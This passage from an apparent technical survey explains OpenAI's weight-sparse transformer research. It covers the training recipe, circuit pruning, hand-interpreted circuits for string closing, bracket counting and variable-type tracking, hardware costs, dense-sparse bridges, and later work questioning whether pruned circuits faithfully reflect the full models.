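The networks in the last three sections were either small or sparse only in their final layer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models that are sparse throughout. They published the work in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. On simple tasks, their models have much smaller circuits than dense models with the same loss. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability.

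### Keeping only the largest weights

The models closely follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and process up to 256 tokens at a time. OpenAI trained them on Python code generated by two larger OpenAI models. This data consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. The researchers hoped that simple data would produce interesting circuits in small models, but did not test how much this choice mattered.

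After every training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training still computes a gradient for every possible connection, so a deleted weight can return, whereas in ordinary magnitude pruning it usually stays deleted. Suppose the limit is two nonzero weights out of four, and the current values are 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. If the next step changes them to 0.88, −0.2, −0.25 and 0.01, the algorithm keeps 0.88 and −0.25, and the third connection replaces the second. The researchers also tried penalizing a smooth approximation of L0, but this gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

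Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights allowed then falls steadily. It reaches its target halfway through training, or 80% of the way through for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. Sparser models need larger training steps, so the algorithm scales the usual step size in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. A hundredfold drop in L0 makes this scaling factor ten times larger. Without this adjustment, reducing L0 gradually brought no benefit.

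Gradient clipping and a step-size warm-up were also important for stability. Clipping scales the gradient down whenever its root-mean-square size exceeds 1. The warm-up raises the step size gradually, usually over the first 1% of training. It kept training stable at larger step sizes, which substantially lowered the best achievable loss.

The optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size plus a constant, ε. Most researchers set ε to about 10⁻⁸, which lets nearly all weights move at similar speeds. Gao and colleagues set it to 0.1, so a weight with a steady gradient of 1 moves at 91% of full speed and one with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves at 1%. This probably makes it rare for deleted weights with weak gradients to return by chance.

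Much of the recipe came from trial and error. For example, a bug made the embeddings (the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back) and the biases switch abruptly from dense to sparse midway through training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in.

### Changes to the transformer

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. GPT-2's method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the channels, which would turn the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3, −1, −1, −1). Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the vector's size, so an inactive channel stays at zero. They also set all but the largest quarter of activations to zero at several points in each layer, because moderate activation sparsity improved their results.

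The researchers kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel so that fewer would stop working. This raised the loss and had an unclear effect on interpretability, and they are not sure they would do it again.

The model keeps one dense part, a bigram table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary. The model looks up the row for the most recent token and adds it to its scores for the next one. After "import", for instance, the row could raise the scores of common module names. Each entry is easy to interpret because it links one token to one possible successor. Because the table covers common pairs, the sparse weights don't have to store them. The table has about 4.2 million entries, which is about as many as the nonzero weights in the attention and MLP layers of an eight-layer model would number if one in 100 remained (about 4 million).

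### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To compare models, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable with `.add` if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

For each task, an algorithm searches for a small set of nodes that can perform it. A node is a single MLP neuron, a single query, key or value channel, or a single residual channel at a point where a layer reads from or writes to it. Each node i has a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the circuit includes the node and 0 if it doesn't. The node then outputs

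mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)āᵢ

where aᵢ is its activation and āᵢ is its average activation over the pretraining data. Removing a node therefore replaces it with a constant. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task and not just for one example.

The search minimises

task loss + c Σ mᵢ

where c is the cost of including a node. The researchers started with a c of about 0.0001 and tuned it for each case. At that value, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.0001.

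Each node has an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and its mask is 1 when τᵢ is positive. Like L0, this step function changes in jumps and has no useful slope. The algorithm uses the step function to run the model but substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it computes gradients:

∂loss/∂τᵢ ≈ ∂loss/∂mᵢ × σ(τᵢ/T)(1 − σ(τᵢ/T))/T

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and T sets how gradual the curve is. With T = 1, the substituted slope is 0.25 when τᵢ is 0 and about 0.20 when τᵢ is −1 or 1. Suppose a node is outside the circuit and the task loss falls at a rate of 0.002 as its mask increases. After subtracting a penalty of 0.0001, the net benefit is 0.0019, so training raises τᵢ and the node may re-enter the circuit. The resulting gradient is a biased approximation, but the method found much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

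After this search, the algorithm finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The pruned models are often over- or underconfident, so the algorithm also rescales and shifts their final scores. The researchers say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

A circuit's size is its number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The researchers take the geometric mean of circuit sizes across tasks, which prevents one large circuit from dominating the result. For example, circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 370.

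Measuring a model in this way takes 5,120 searches. The results depend heavily on settings such as c and T, so the researchers ran the search 256 times for each model on each of the 20 tasks.

The measure may also favour sparse models, because it counts edges after pruning only nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others in a dense model, all 100 connections count, including any that the task doesn't need. In a sparse model, the same number of nodes might have only a few connections. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly. A later section discusses doubts about whether the circuits show what the full model does.

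### Smaller circuits at the same loss

At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly replicated this result with models trained on short stories. He measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the extra edges in dense models do not affect his results. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Drori usually replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, though he later suggested that averages might have been more faithful.

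Gao and colleagues describe a frontier between loss and circuit size. If the total number of weights is fixed, lowering L0 moves a model along this frontier and trades capability for interpretability, since the circuits get smaller but the loss rises.

Making the model larger without raising L0 improves the frontier. If the number of residual channels and neurons doubles while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each weight matrix has four times as many entries, and the fraction that is nonzero falls to a quarter of what it was. Training can then place the same number of connections in four times as many possible positions. There are also more neurons to represent concepts, so fewer concepts may need to share one.

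Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it usually did not improve the frontier. A longer-trained model may use more of its parts for a task than the task needs, but the researchers do not give a cause.

The conclusions also depend on using circuit size as the measure of interpretability. In another test, the researchers allowed each node in a circuit to take only two values. If a circuit still works under this restriction, an explanation needs to cover only when each node is high or low, not why it has a particular strength. By this measure, models of a given size generally did better with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. This test does not match intuitive understanding perfectly either. One node in a bracket-counting circuit is understandable but fails the test because it has three clear values, for positions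 outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

### Why a model full of zeros is expensive

The hardware multiplies by every weight, including the zeros, so the compute needed depends on the total number of weights, even though a model with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero should in principle need very little arithmetic. The best way to improve the frontier is to widen the model, which mostly adds zeros. In the example above, doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute for each training step, while the number of connections stays the same.

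Graphics processors (GPUs) handle scattered zeros badly because their fastest circuits, called Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero values, so almost no block is empty and the processor can't save time by skipping blocks.

The GPU's general-purpose circuits can instead pick out individual weights. On an Nvidia H100, they perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. By that ratio, the general-purpose circuits could be faster only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Finding and moving individual weights takes extra time, and Gao and colleagues found an advantage only when fewer than 1% were nonzero.

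Tensor Cores do support one regular form of sparsity, in which at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This can at most double their speed, and the gain was usually smaller in the researchers' tests.

Faster software for sparse matrices would not be enough for training. For each weight matrix, a training step needs three multiplications of about equal size:

- The first computes the layer's output from its input.
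- The second passes the error back to the previous layer.
- The third computes the gradient for the weights.

The first two multiply a sparse matrix by a dense one, so better software could speed them up. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because the algorithm uses a gradient for every possible connection to select which removed connections to restore. Even if the first two took no time, the step would still need a third of the original arithmetic.

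The optimiser also stores two running averages for every weight, including those that are zero. Keeping these averages only for the most important weights made training noticeably worse. Starting from a dense model makes training less efficient, since a sparse representation saves nothing until most of the weights are zero. Selecting the largest weights and activations also takes significant time.

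### Engineering problems and hardware limits

Gao and colleagues consider most of these problems solvable. They wrote a faster way to select the largest values by searching for a cut-off instead of sorting everything. They suggest deciding less often, or only approximately, which connections to restore, so that training does not need the full gradient at every step. A different optimiser could store less. In some experiments, L0 fell to its target within the first few steps and the final loss was similar, so a long dense phase may be unnecessary. Many neurons still go dead during training, and reviving them would make better use of each model.

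They left most of this out of their training code because it would have made the code harder to change between experiments. The figure of 100 to 1,000 times therefore applies to a research system that they did not optimise for speed.

They regard another part of the gap as fundamental. Any chip that processes weights in blocks will use most of its memory traffic to move zeros. A chip designed for scattered weights would have to send each one separately to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. By this argument, sparse models can become much more efficient than they are now, but hardware will always process dense models more efficiently. In his summary of the work, Gao considers it unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train frontier models directly. He aims for a fully interpretable model of moderate size,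 perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

An interpretable sparse model that matches GPT-3 is still a long way off, and cheaper compute alone may not be enough to get there. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, though a sparse model might not need as many to match it. The researchers suggest that much wider models might help. Their models have thousands of channels, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions of features.

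### Attempts to lower the cost in 2026

Drori released training code that ran about three times as fast as OpenAI's in his tests and can use several GPUs. His models combine a sparse core with a dense output layer. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), this design loses less capability than making the whole model sparse. Their paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studies Drori's models and one that OpenAI released, all of them small.

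Better GPU software for irregular sparsity now exists, but for activations rather than weights. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used an L1 penalty to make over 99% of MLP activations zero, with little effect on performance. Their software made models with billions of parameters up to 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% faster to train.

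Sparse activations are easier for a GPU to exploit than sparse weights. When a neuron is inactive, the processor can skip a whole row or column of weights, and when it is active, the processor can read the whole row or column at once. Zeros scattered through the weights have no such pattern. Even so, removing 99% of these activations saved only about a fifth of the time, which shows that the time saved in practice can be much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic.

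Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, applied OpenAI's training method to predicting the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their main models have about 416 million weights, of which 25% to 90% are zero, and each was trained on 5 billion tokens. Even the sparsest has about 42 million nonzero weights, or one in ten, which is a hundred times the proportion in OpenAI's sparsest models. Because the models are so much less sparse and the proofs use only a few fixed rules, the work does not show that the original method scales to more capable language models. With 75% of the weights at zero, accuracy remained high when the proofs came in a narrow range of formats, but fell when training covered more formats.

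OpenAI identified two ways around the cost, which were to train sparse models more efficiently or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second by training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate sparse model. They replace each weight matrix W in a dense model with the product of two sparse matrices:

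W ≈ AB

Between A and B is a new set of units. Each unit reads from the few inputs where its column of A is nonzero, and writes to the few outputs where its row of B is nonzero. A unit that reads from three inputs and writes to four outputs needs only seven nonzero weights, but it affects 12 entries of W. The product can therefore look dense although both factors are sparse. The method chooses A and B to minimise

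E‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is an input that the layer receives on real text. This puts the most effort into reproducing W on the inputs that the model actually encounters.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, which cut the number of nonzero weights by about 68%. Small errors accumulated across the layers, so they trained the remaining weights further without adding connections. For comparison, they also trained a model from scratch with OpenAI's sparse method.

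| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Factorised GPT-2 after further training | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The factorised model reached the same loss with less than 1% as much text. That figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so the reduction applies only when a suitable dense model already exists. Both models kept about a third as many weights as GPT-2 has in these layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about extreme sparsity.

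On two of four tasks, the circuits in the two models were similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely lowered or even raised its score, whereas removing the factorised model's circuit did lower its score. The model trained from scratch may not have learned those two tasks well. If so, the comparison is not a good test of sparse training.

The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. Yan and colleagues replaced only one MLP matrix in it, so errors could not accumulate as they had in GPT-2.

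## Three circuits read by hand in a weight-sparse transformer

A circuit with few edges may still be impossible to understand, so Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits for three of their 20 tasks by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. They described the role of each node in words and checked the descriptions by swapping in activations from other prompts. They also removed nodes that the pruning algorithm had kept but that hardly affected the task.

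The three tasks were chosen because they seemed simple, so the other 17 circuits are probably harder to read. The prompts also avoid awkward tokens. For example, an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark is always a single token, but a quotation mark elsewhere may merge with its neighbours in various ways. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the first circuit comes from an older model with 118 million weights, including zeros, and the other two come from a model with 475 million.

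### Closing a string

In the quotation-mark task, the model sees `print("` or `print('` and some text, and has to choose between `")` and `')`. It does this in four steps:

1. One residual channel carries information about double quotation marks and another about single ones. Two neurons in the first MLP layer each read one of these channels, so one neuron detects `("` and the other detects `('`.
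2. Both neurons write to two further channels. The "quote detector" channel is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type" channel is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
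4. The head writes the type to a fifth channel at the last token, and the model outputs the matching mark.

(The paper's main text calls the quote detector and quote type neurons, but its diagram shows that they are channels that the neurons write to.)

Suppose the opening token has a match score of 6 and the other 19 tokens have scores of 0. Attention turns each score s into eˢ and divides by the sum of these values, so the opening token gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or 96% of the attention. If the quote type is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for any other token, the head outputs +0.96 for a double mark and −0.96 for a single one.

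The circuit has nine edges. Two lead into the neurons, four lead from the neurons to the detector and type channels, one leads into the key, one into the value, and one from the value to the last channel. The circuit has 12 nodes because the paper counts reading from a channel and writing to it as separate nodes.

The researchers are confident that this is how the model closes strings on their prompts. To test whether the query is constant, they fixed it at one value on all kinds of code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore preserves about 82% of what the query contributes, and the rest must depend on the text.

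Some of the nodes also have the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, the last channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this channel as an especially clear example, and not all the nodes are so specific.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that it works as follows:

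1. **Detection.** The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds them up, which makes it an open-bracket detector.
2. **Averaging.** The query of the layer 2 head is almost zero, so every token gets about the same score and the same share of attention. The head therefore averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth.
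3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. If the depth is high enough, the head writes to a "nested list" channel, which makes the model output `]]`.

If the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the depth signal is

depth = opening brackets / tokens so far

Nothing in this description subtracts closing brackets, so the signal measures how common opening brackets are rather than the true depth.

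The third step needs a way to turn a gradual signal into a yes-or-no answer. The layer 4 head has an attention sink, which is a learned constant that absorbs attention when no token has a high enough score. If n tokens all have the score s and the sink has the score c, the tokens' share of the attention is

n eˢ / (n eˢ + eᶜ)

This share rises quickly from almost 0 to almost 1 as s passes a certain point. The table uses invented values, s = 160 × depth and c = 15, to show how the circuit behaves on four prompts.

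| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Attention on tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 2% | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 98% | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 4% | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 98% | `]]` (wrong) |

### Failures predicted from the bracket circuit

The researchers tested the real model for both kinds of mistake. Above a flat list, they added a code comment that read "Don't get distracted:" and ended with an unmatched opening bracket. The model then closed the flat list with `]]`, as expected from the circuit.

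They also gave the model nested lists of increasing length, up to roughly 70 elements. More tokens dilute the average, so the depth signal should shrink until the model treats the nested list as flat. This happened, and the errors closely followed the fall in the depth channel's activation.

The long-list test is stronger evidence than a tidy diagram because the researchers ran it on the whole model, not just the pruned circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that a pruned circuit can look readable and still behave differently from the full model. In the long-list test, the circuit predicted mistakes by the full model on prompts unlike those used to find the circuit.

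Dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. This shared failure makes it more plausible that dense models also average over brackets, but a model could lose track of a long list for other reasons. A stronger test would be to look for a depth signal inside a dense model and check whether it shrinks with length in the same way.

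### What the bracket diagram leaves out

The published diagram of the bracket circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but the researchers had to simplify the circuit by hand to make it that small. Two other parts of the model also help with the task.

Attention layer 3 writes to the same depth channel as layer 2. One of its heads does essentially the same computation as the layer 2 head, and another copies that head's result, so layer 3 appears to amplify the signal. The researchers deleted this layer from the circuit and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate. The model's last MLP layer similarly strengthens the final answer, and the researchers replaced it by scaling up the "nested list" channel.

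Rescaling can hide superposition. Suppose two nodes each carry half of a signal, and each also has another function. If one is deleted and the other doubled, the simplified circuit still performs the task, but it no longer shows that the model had spread the signal over two nodes with mixed roles.

The researchers tested whether the deleted parts were redundant by replacing each one's output with a linear function of the signal it seemed to amplify and measuring the loss on ordinary code.

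| Part | Rise in loss if set to zero | Rise in loss with linear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's output to the depth channel | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
| Last MLP layer's contribution | 0.000269 | 0.000058 |

The replacement avoids about four fifths of the damage in both cases. The researchers reasonably describe the parts as mostly redundant, but the remaining fifth of the damage suggests that the parts also do something the simplified circuit leaves out.

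### Tracking a variable's type

In the third task, the code sets a variable named `current` to either `set()` or an empty string, `""`. When `current` appears again several lines later, the model has to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

The model cannot simply look back at the first `current`. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so when it processed that token it had not yet reached the type. The information is at the later token, `set()` or `""`, but nothing in that token says which variable it belongs to. The circuit solves this with two copying steps:

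1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At the `set()` or `""` token, it copies in the name `current` from just before. That position now holds both the type and the name.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and looks for positions with a matching key. It finds the `set()` or `""` token and copies the type to the last position, where the model chooses between `.add` and `+=`.

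If the code sets `current` to `set()` and then has a loop that handles other variables, the second head can skip the loop and attend directly to the token labelled `current`.

This circuit uses four query–key channels and three value channels across the two heads. The paper presents the explanation as a rough outline, and OpenAI says its more complicated circuits are harder to explain completely. In the version of the task that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand, the variable always has the same name, so the result does not show that the same channels would track a variable called `total`. They wrote another version with varying names but did not interpret it by hand. They also report no failures predicted from this circuit, so there is less evidence for it than for the bracket circuit.

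### Reading circuits without a task

In all three cases, the researchers started with a task and used a pruning algorithm to choose which nodes to examine. They hope people will eventually be able to read a sparse model without this help, by working out what its nodes represent and then following the edges between them. To estimate how hard that would be, they counted all the edges that connect each circuit's parts to the rest of the network, whether or not the task uses them.

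| Circuit | Parts | Edges | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not easily |
| Parts left out of the bracket circuit | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 | |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Perhaps not easily |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, so someone starting from its neurons and attention channels would have to rule out the other 32. This seems manageable, whereas a single MLP neuron in a dense model with 2,048 residual channels would have 4,096 edges.

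The bracket circuit is much harder to read. Its six channels have about 47 edges each, compared with about 10 for each part of the string circuit, and the number of possible paths multiplies at every step. Following every edge for two steps could give 100 paths if each node had 10 edges, and more than 2,000 if each had 47. These counts exclude the 1,217 edges of the parts that the researchers simplified away, which someone without task data would not know to ignore.

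A circuit can be hard to read for reasons other than its number of edges. The variable-type circuit has about 14 edges per channel, not many more than the string circuit, but its second head matches names using three query–key channels together. A person looking at only one of those channels might not recognise its role.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether single weights can be interpreted without reference to a task. They deleted one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed on ordinary text, and had a language model write short rules for where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied, and separately only where it did not. If the first restoration repairs 90% of the damage and the second repairs 5%, the rule scores 0.90, the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no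 more than half of the text.

The two weights that feed the string circuit's neurons scored 0.99 and 0.98, which supports the hand-written descriptions. Other inputs to the same neurons were less clear, and two scored only 0.34 and 0.00.

Another weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. A weight can seem meaningless because the rules used to describe it are too simple.

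Of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled across OpenAI's model, 15% had rules that held reliably on new text. The figures were 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models trained on other kinds of text. This is encouraging for reading sparse models without tasks, although most of the weights still lack a reliable description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what each weight computes and how the weights combine into a circuit.

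### Bridges to dense models

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues linked it to a sparse one through bridges, the learned maps mentioned in the previous section. A bridge comes before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest activations, while the decoder is purely linear. A bridge is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the residual channels of a working language model.

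The sparse model still learns to predict text, but the training adds three further losses:

- The first penalises errors in translation, so that the encoder accurately predicts the sparse activations from the dense ones and the decoder does the reverse.
- The second runs the dense model up to some layer, converts its activations and finishes in the sparse model. It penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the dense model alone.
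- The third does the same in the other direction, starting in the sparse model and finishing in the dense one.

The second and third losses encourage the two models to perform corresponding computations at each layer, since otherwise one could not replace the other partway through. Training would ideally cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but a model with four attention layers and four MLP layers has 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so the researchers used only those with a single switch between the two models.

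They then tested whether changing one understandable channel in the sparse model could guide a change in the dense model. They took the channel's activation on the actual prompt, a, and its activation on a contrasting prompt, a′. The change to the dense model's activations is

Δh = s(a′ − a)v

where v is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, and s is a steering strength between 0 and 1. If the channel is 2 for a double quotation mark and −2 for a single one, steering halfway from double to single adds −2v.

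Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, each with its own four-layer sparse model.

**Quotation marks.** The sparse model had a channel for quote type, much like the one in the string circuit. When the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and steered the model towards a single one, the probability that it would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

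**Colons.** In Python, a line that reads `while True` needs a colon, but `return True` does not. The sparse model had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. The researchers gave the dense model a prompt ending in `return True` and steered it towards `while True`. The probability of a colon increased, but less steeply than in the first experiment, and they describe the edit as partial. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the axis of the plot agrees with the text.)

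The paper plots both effects on logarithmic scales, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. So a steep curve does not necessarily mean that the dense model usually changed its answer.

The experiments show that the bridges can find directions that influence a dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit, because many different mechanisms could respond to a change in the same direction. The researchers also chose the channels by hand and tested only two. As further evidence that the models are alike, they found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, about as much as two dense models trained from different random seeds do. But models can make similar mistakes for different reasons.

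Bridges could be useful even if a sparse model never matches a whole frontier model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on examples of an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute than trying to explain everything the dense model does.

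## Whether the extracted circuits show what the model does

A pruned circuit explains the full model only if the full model performs the task in the same way. Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits meet this condition, but concede that the tests are not conclusive. Later experiments on similar models produced circuits that were small and readable but did not match what the full model was doing.

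### OpenAI's two checks

Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit is sufficient for its task by fixing every node outside it at that node's average activation. The circuit still performed the task. They then tested whether the circuit is necessary by ablating only its nodes. Performance fell severely, although the circuits contain a tiny fraction of the model's nodes.

Fixing nodes at their average activations can create conditions that never occur in the full model. If a node's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, its average is 2, a value it never takes. The circuit only has to work with this artificial value, and the pruning algorithm chooses the circuit's nodes to work with it.

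### Causal scrubbing

A stricter test replaces activations with ones the network produces on other inputs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes one that starts with a precise hypothesis about what each part of a network represents.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines their results and node C is irrelevant. If this is right, two kinds of swap should not affect performance:

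- Swapping activations that mean the same thing. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other.
- Swapping activations that do not matter. C's activation can come from any input at all. The same goes for any influence of the second and third numbers on A.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes a random permitted swap at every step. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. More detailed hypotheses imply more swaps, so they are harder to satisfy. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The hypothesis that three attention heads pass the important information to the output recovered 93% of the model's performance. After the researchers added claims about how those heads get their information, the hypothesis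 recovered 72%.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples where a wrong hypothesis still passes because the swaps improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Some circuits tolerate the first kind of swap, but many do not. In early experiments, the second kind alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

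They nevertheless defend mean ablation as a reasonable substitute. Unrealistic averages matter only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant. They argue that even then, these values should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Averaging can also remove variation the model needs, and they checked that the circuits were necessary partly to reduce this risk.

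They also prefer mean ablation to activation patching, which takes replacement values from a paired prompt with a different answer. In one version of their variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name varies between pairs. Patching therefore preserves the name even in nodes outside the circuit, so the circuit can omit the step that copies it. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem by drawing replacements from the whole dataset.

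The argument that unrealistic values usually do harm is weaker here because the circuits are not random. The pruning algorithm searches for combinations that perform well, so it may find the unusual ones where unrealistic values help.

### Drori's tests on short stories

Drori examined this possibility in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The sparse models kept between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights. He then extracted circuits for three tasks:

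- Choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach,".
- Choosing "him" or "her" after a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun should refer to the first person.
- Choosing a question mark or a full stop at the end of a short sentence.

The sparse models had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks, but the result for question marks was weaker. The circuits also looked readable. In one question-mark circuit, a value channel is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns. The attention head gives more weight to earlier words, so "do you" produces a positive total and "you do" a negative one.

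Drori then looked for differences between the circuits and the full models, and found four kinds of evidence that the circuits were unfaithful.

He turned the first task into a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the "correct" word. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The nonsense circuit may use the model's real ability to distinguish male and female names, but the model had no reason to learn a link between gender and these two words. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, though 30 nodes is still a small circuit.

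The pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task leaves out how the full model finds the name. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because its value nodes are active almost only on names. Equal attention is not always a sign of an unfaithful circuit. OpenAI's bracket circuit also averages over tokens, and in that case the full model made the mistakes that averaging would cause.

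Some nodes behave differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node suppresses "him", and its activation at the last token depends on whether the first name is female. In the full model, its activation there does not depend on the first name. A node in a question-mark circuit distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning. In a third, less convincing example, a node is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model, so it may carry much the same information with a different baseline.

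**Wrong answers on new prompts.** For the "him" or "her" task, Drori pruned using only prompts that named one male and one female character. Two rules fit all of these prompts, but they disagree when both characters have the same gender:

| Names in the prompt | Correct pronoun | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Alex (both male) | him | him | her |

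He ran the pruning algorithm 100 times on one model, with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would. The full model was right on 81% of these prompts and 89% of the original prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

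The full model might also contain a weak version of the second rule, which would help explain why it did worse on same-gender prompts. In that case, pruning would have found a real but minor part of the model, but someone relying on the circuit would still expect the model to fail on prompts where it usually succeeds.

The variation between runs is a problem in itself, because a researcher who ran the algorithm once could have found either rule. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the general problem as circuit non-uniqueness, in which different circuits preserve nearly all of a model's performance on the same task. The problem is especially serious when the circuits share few connections.

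### How pruning can create a mechanism

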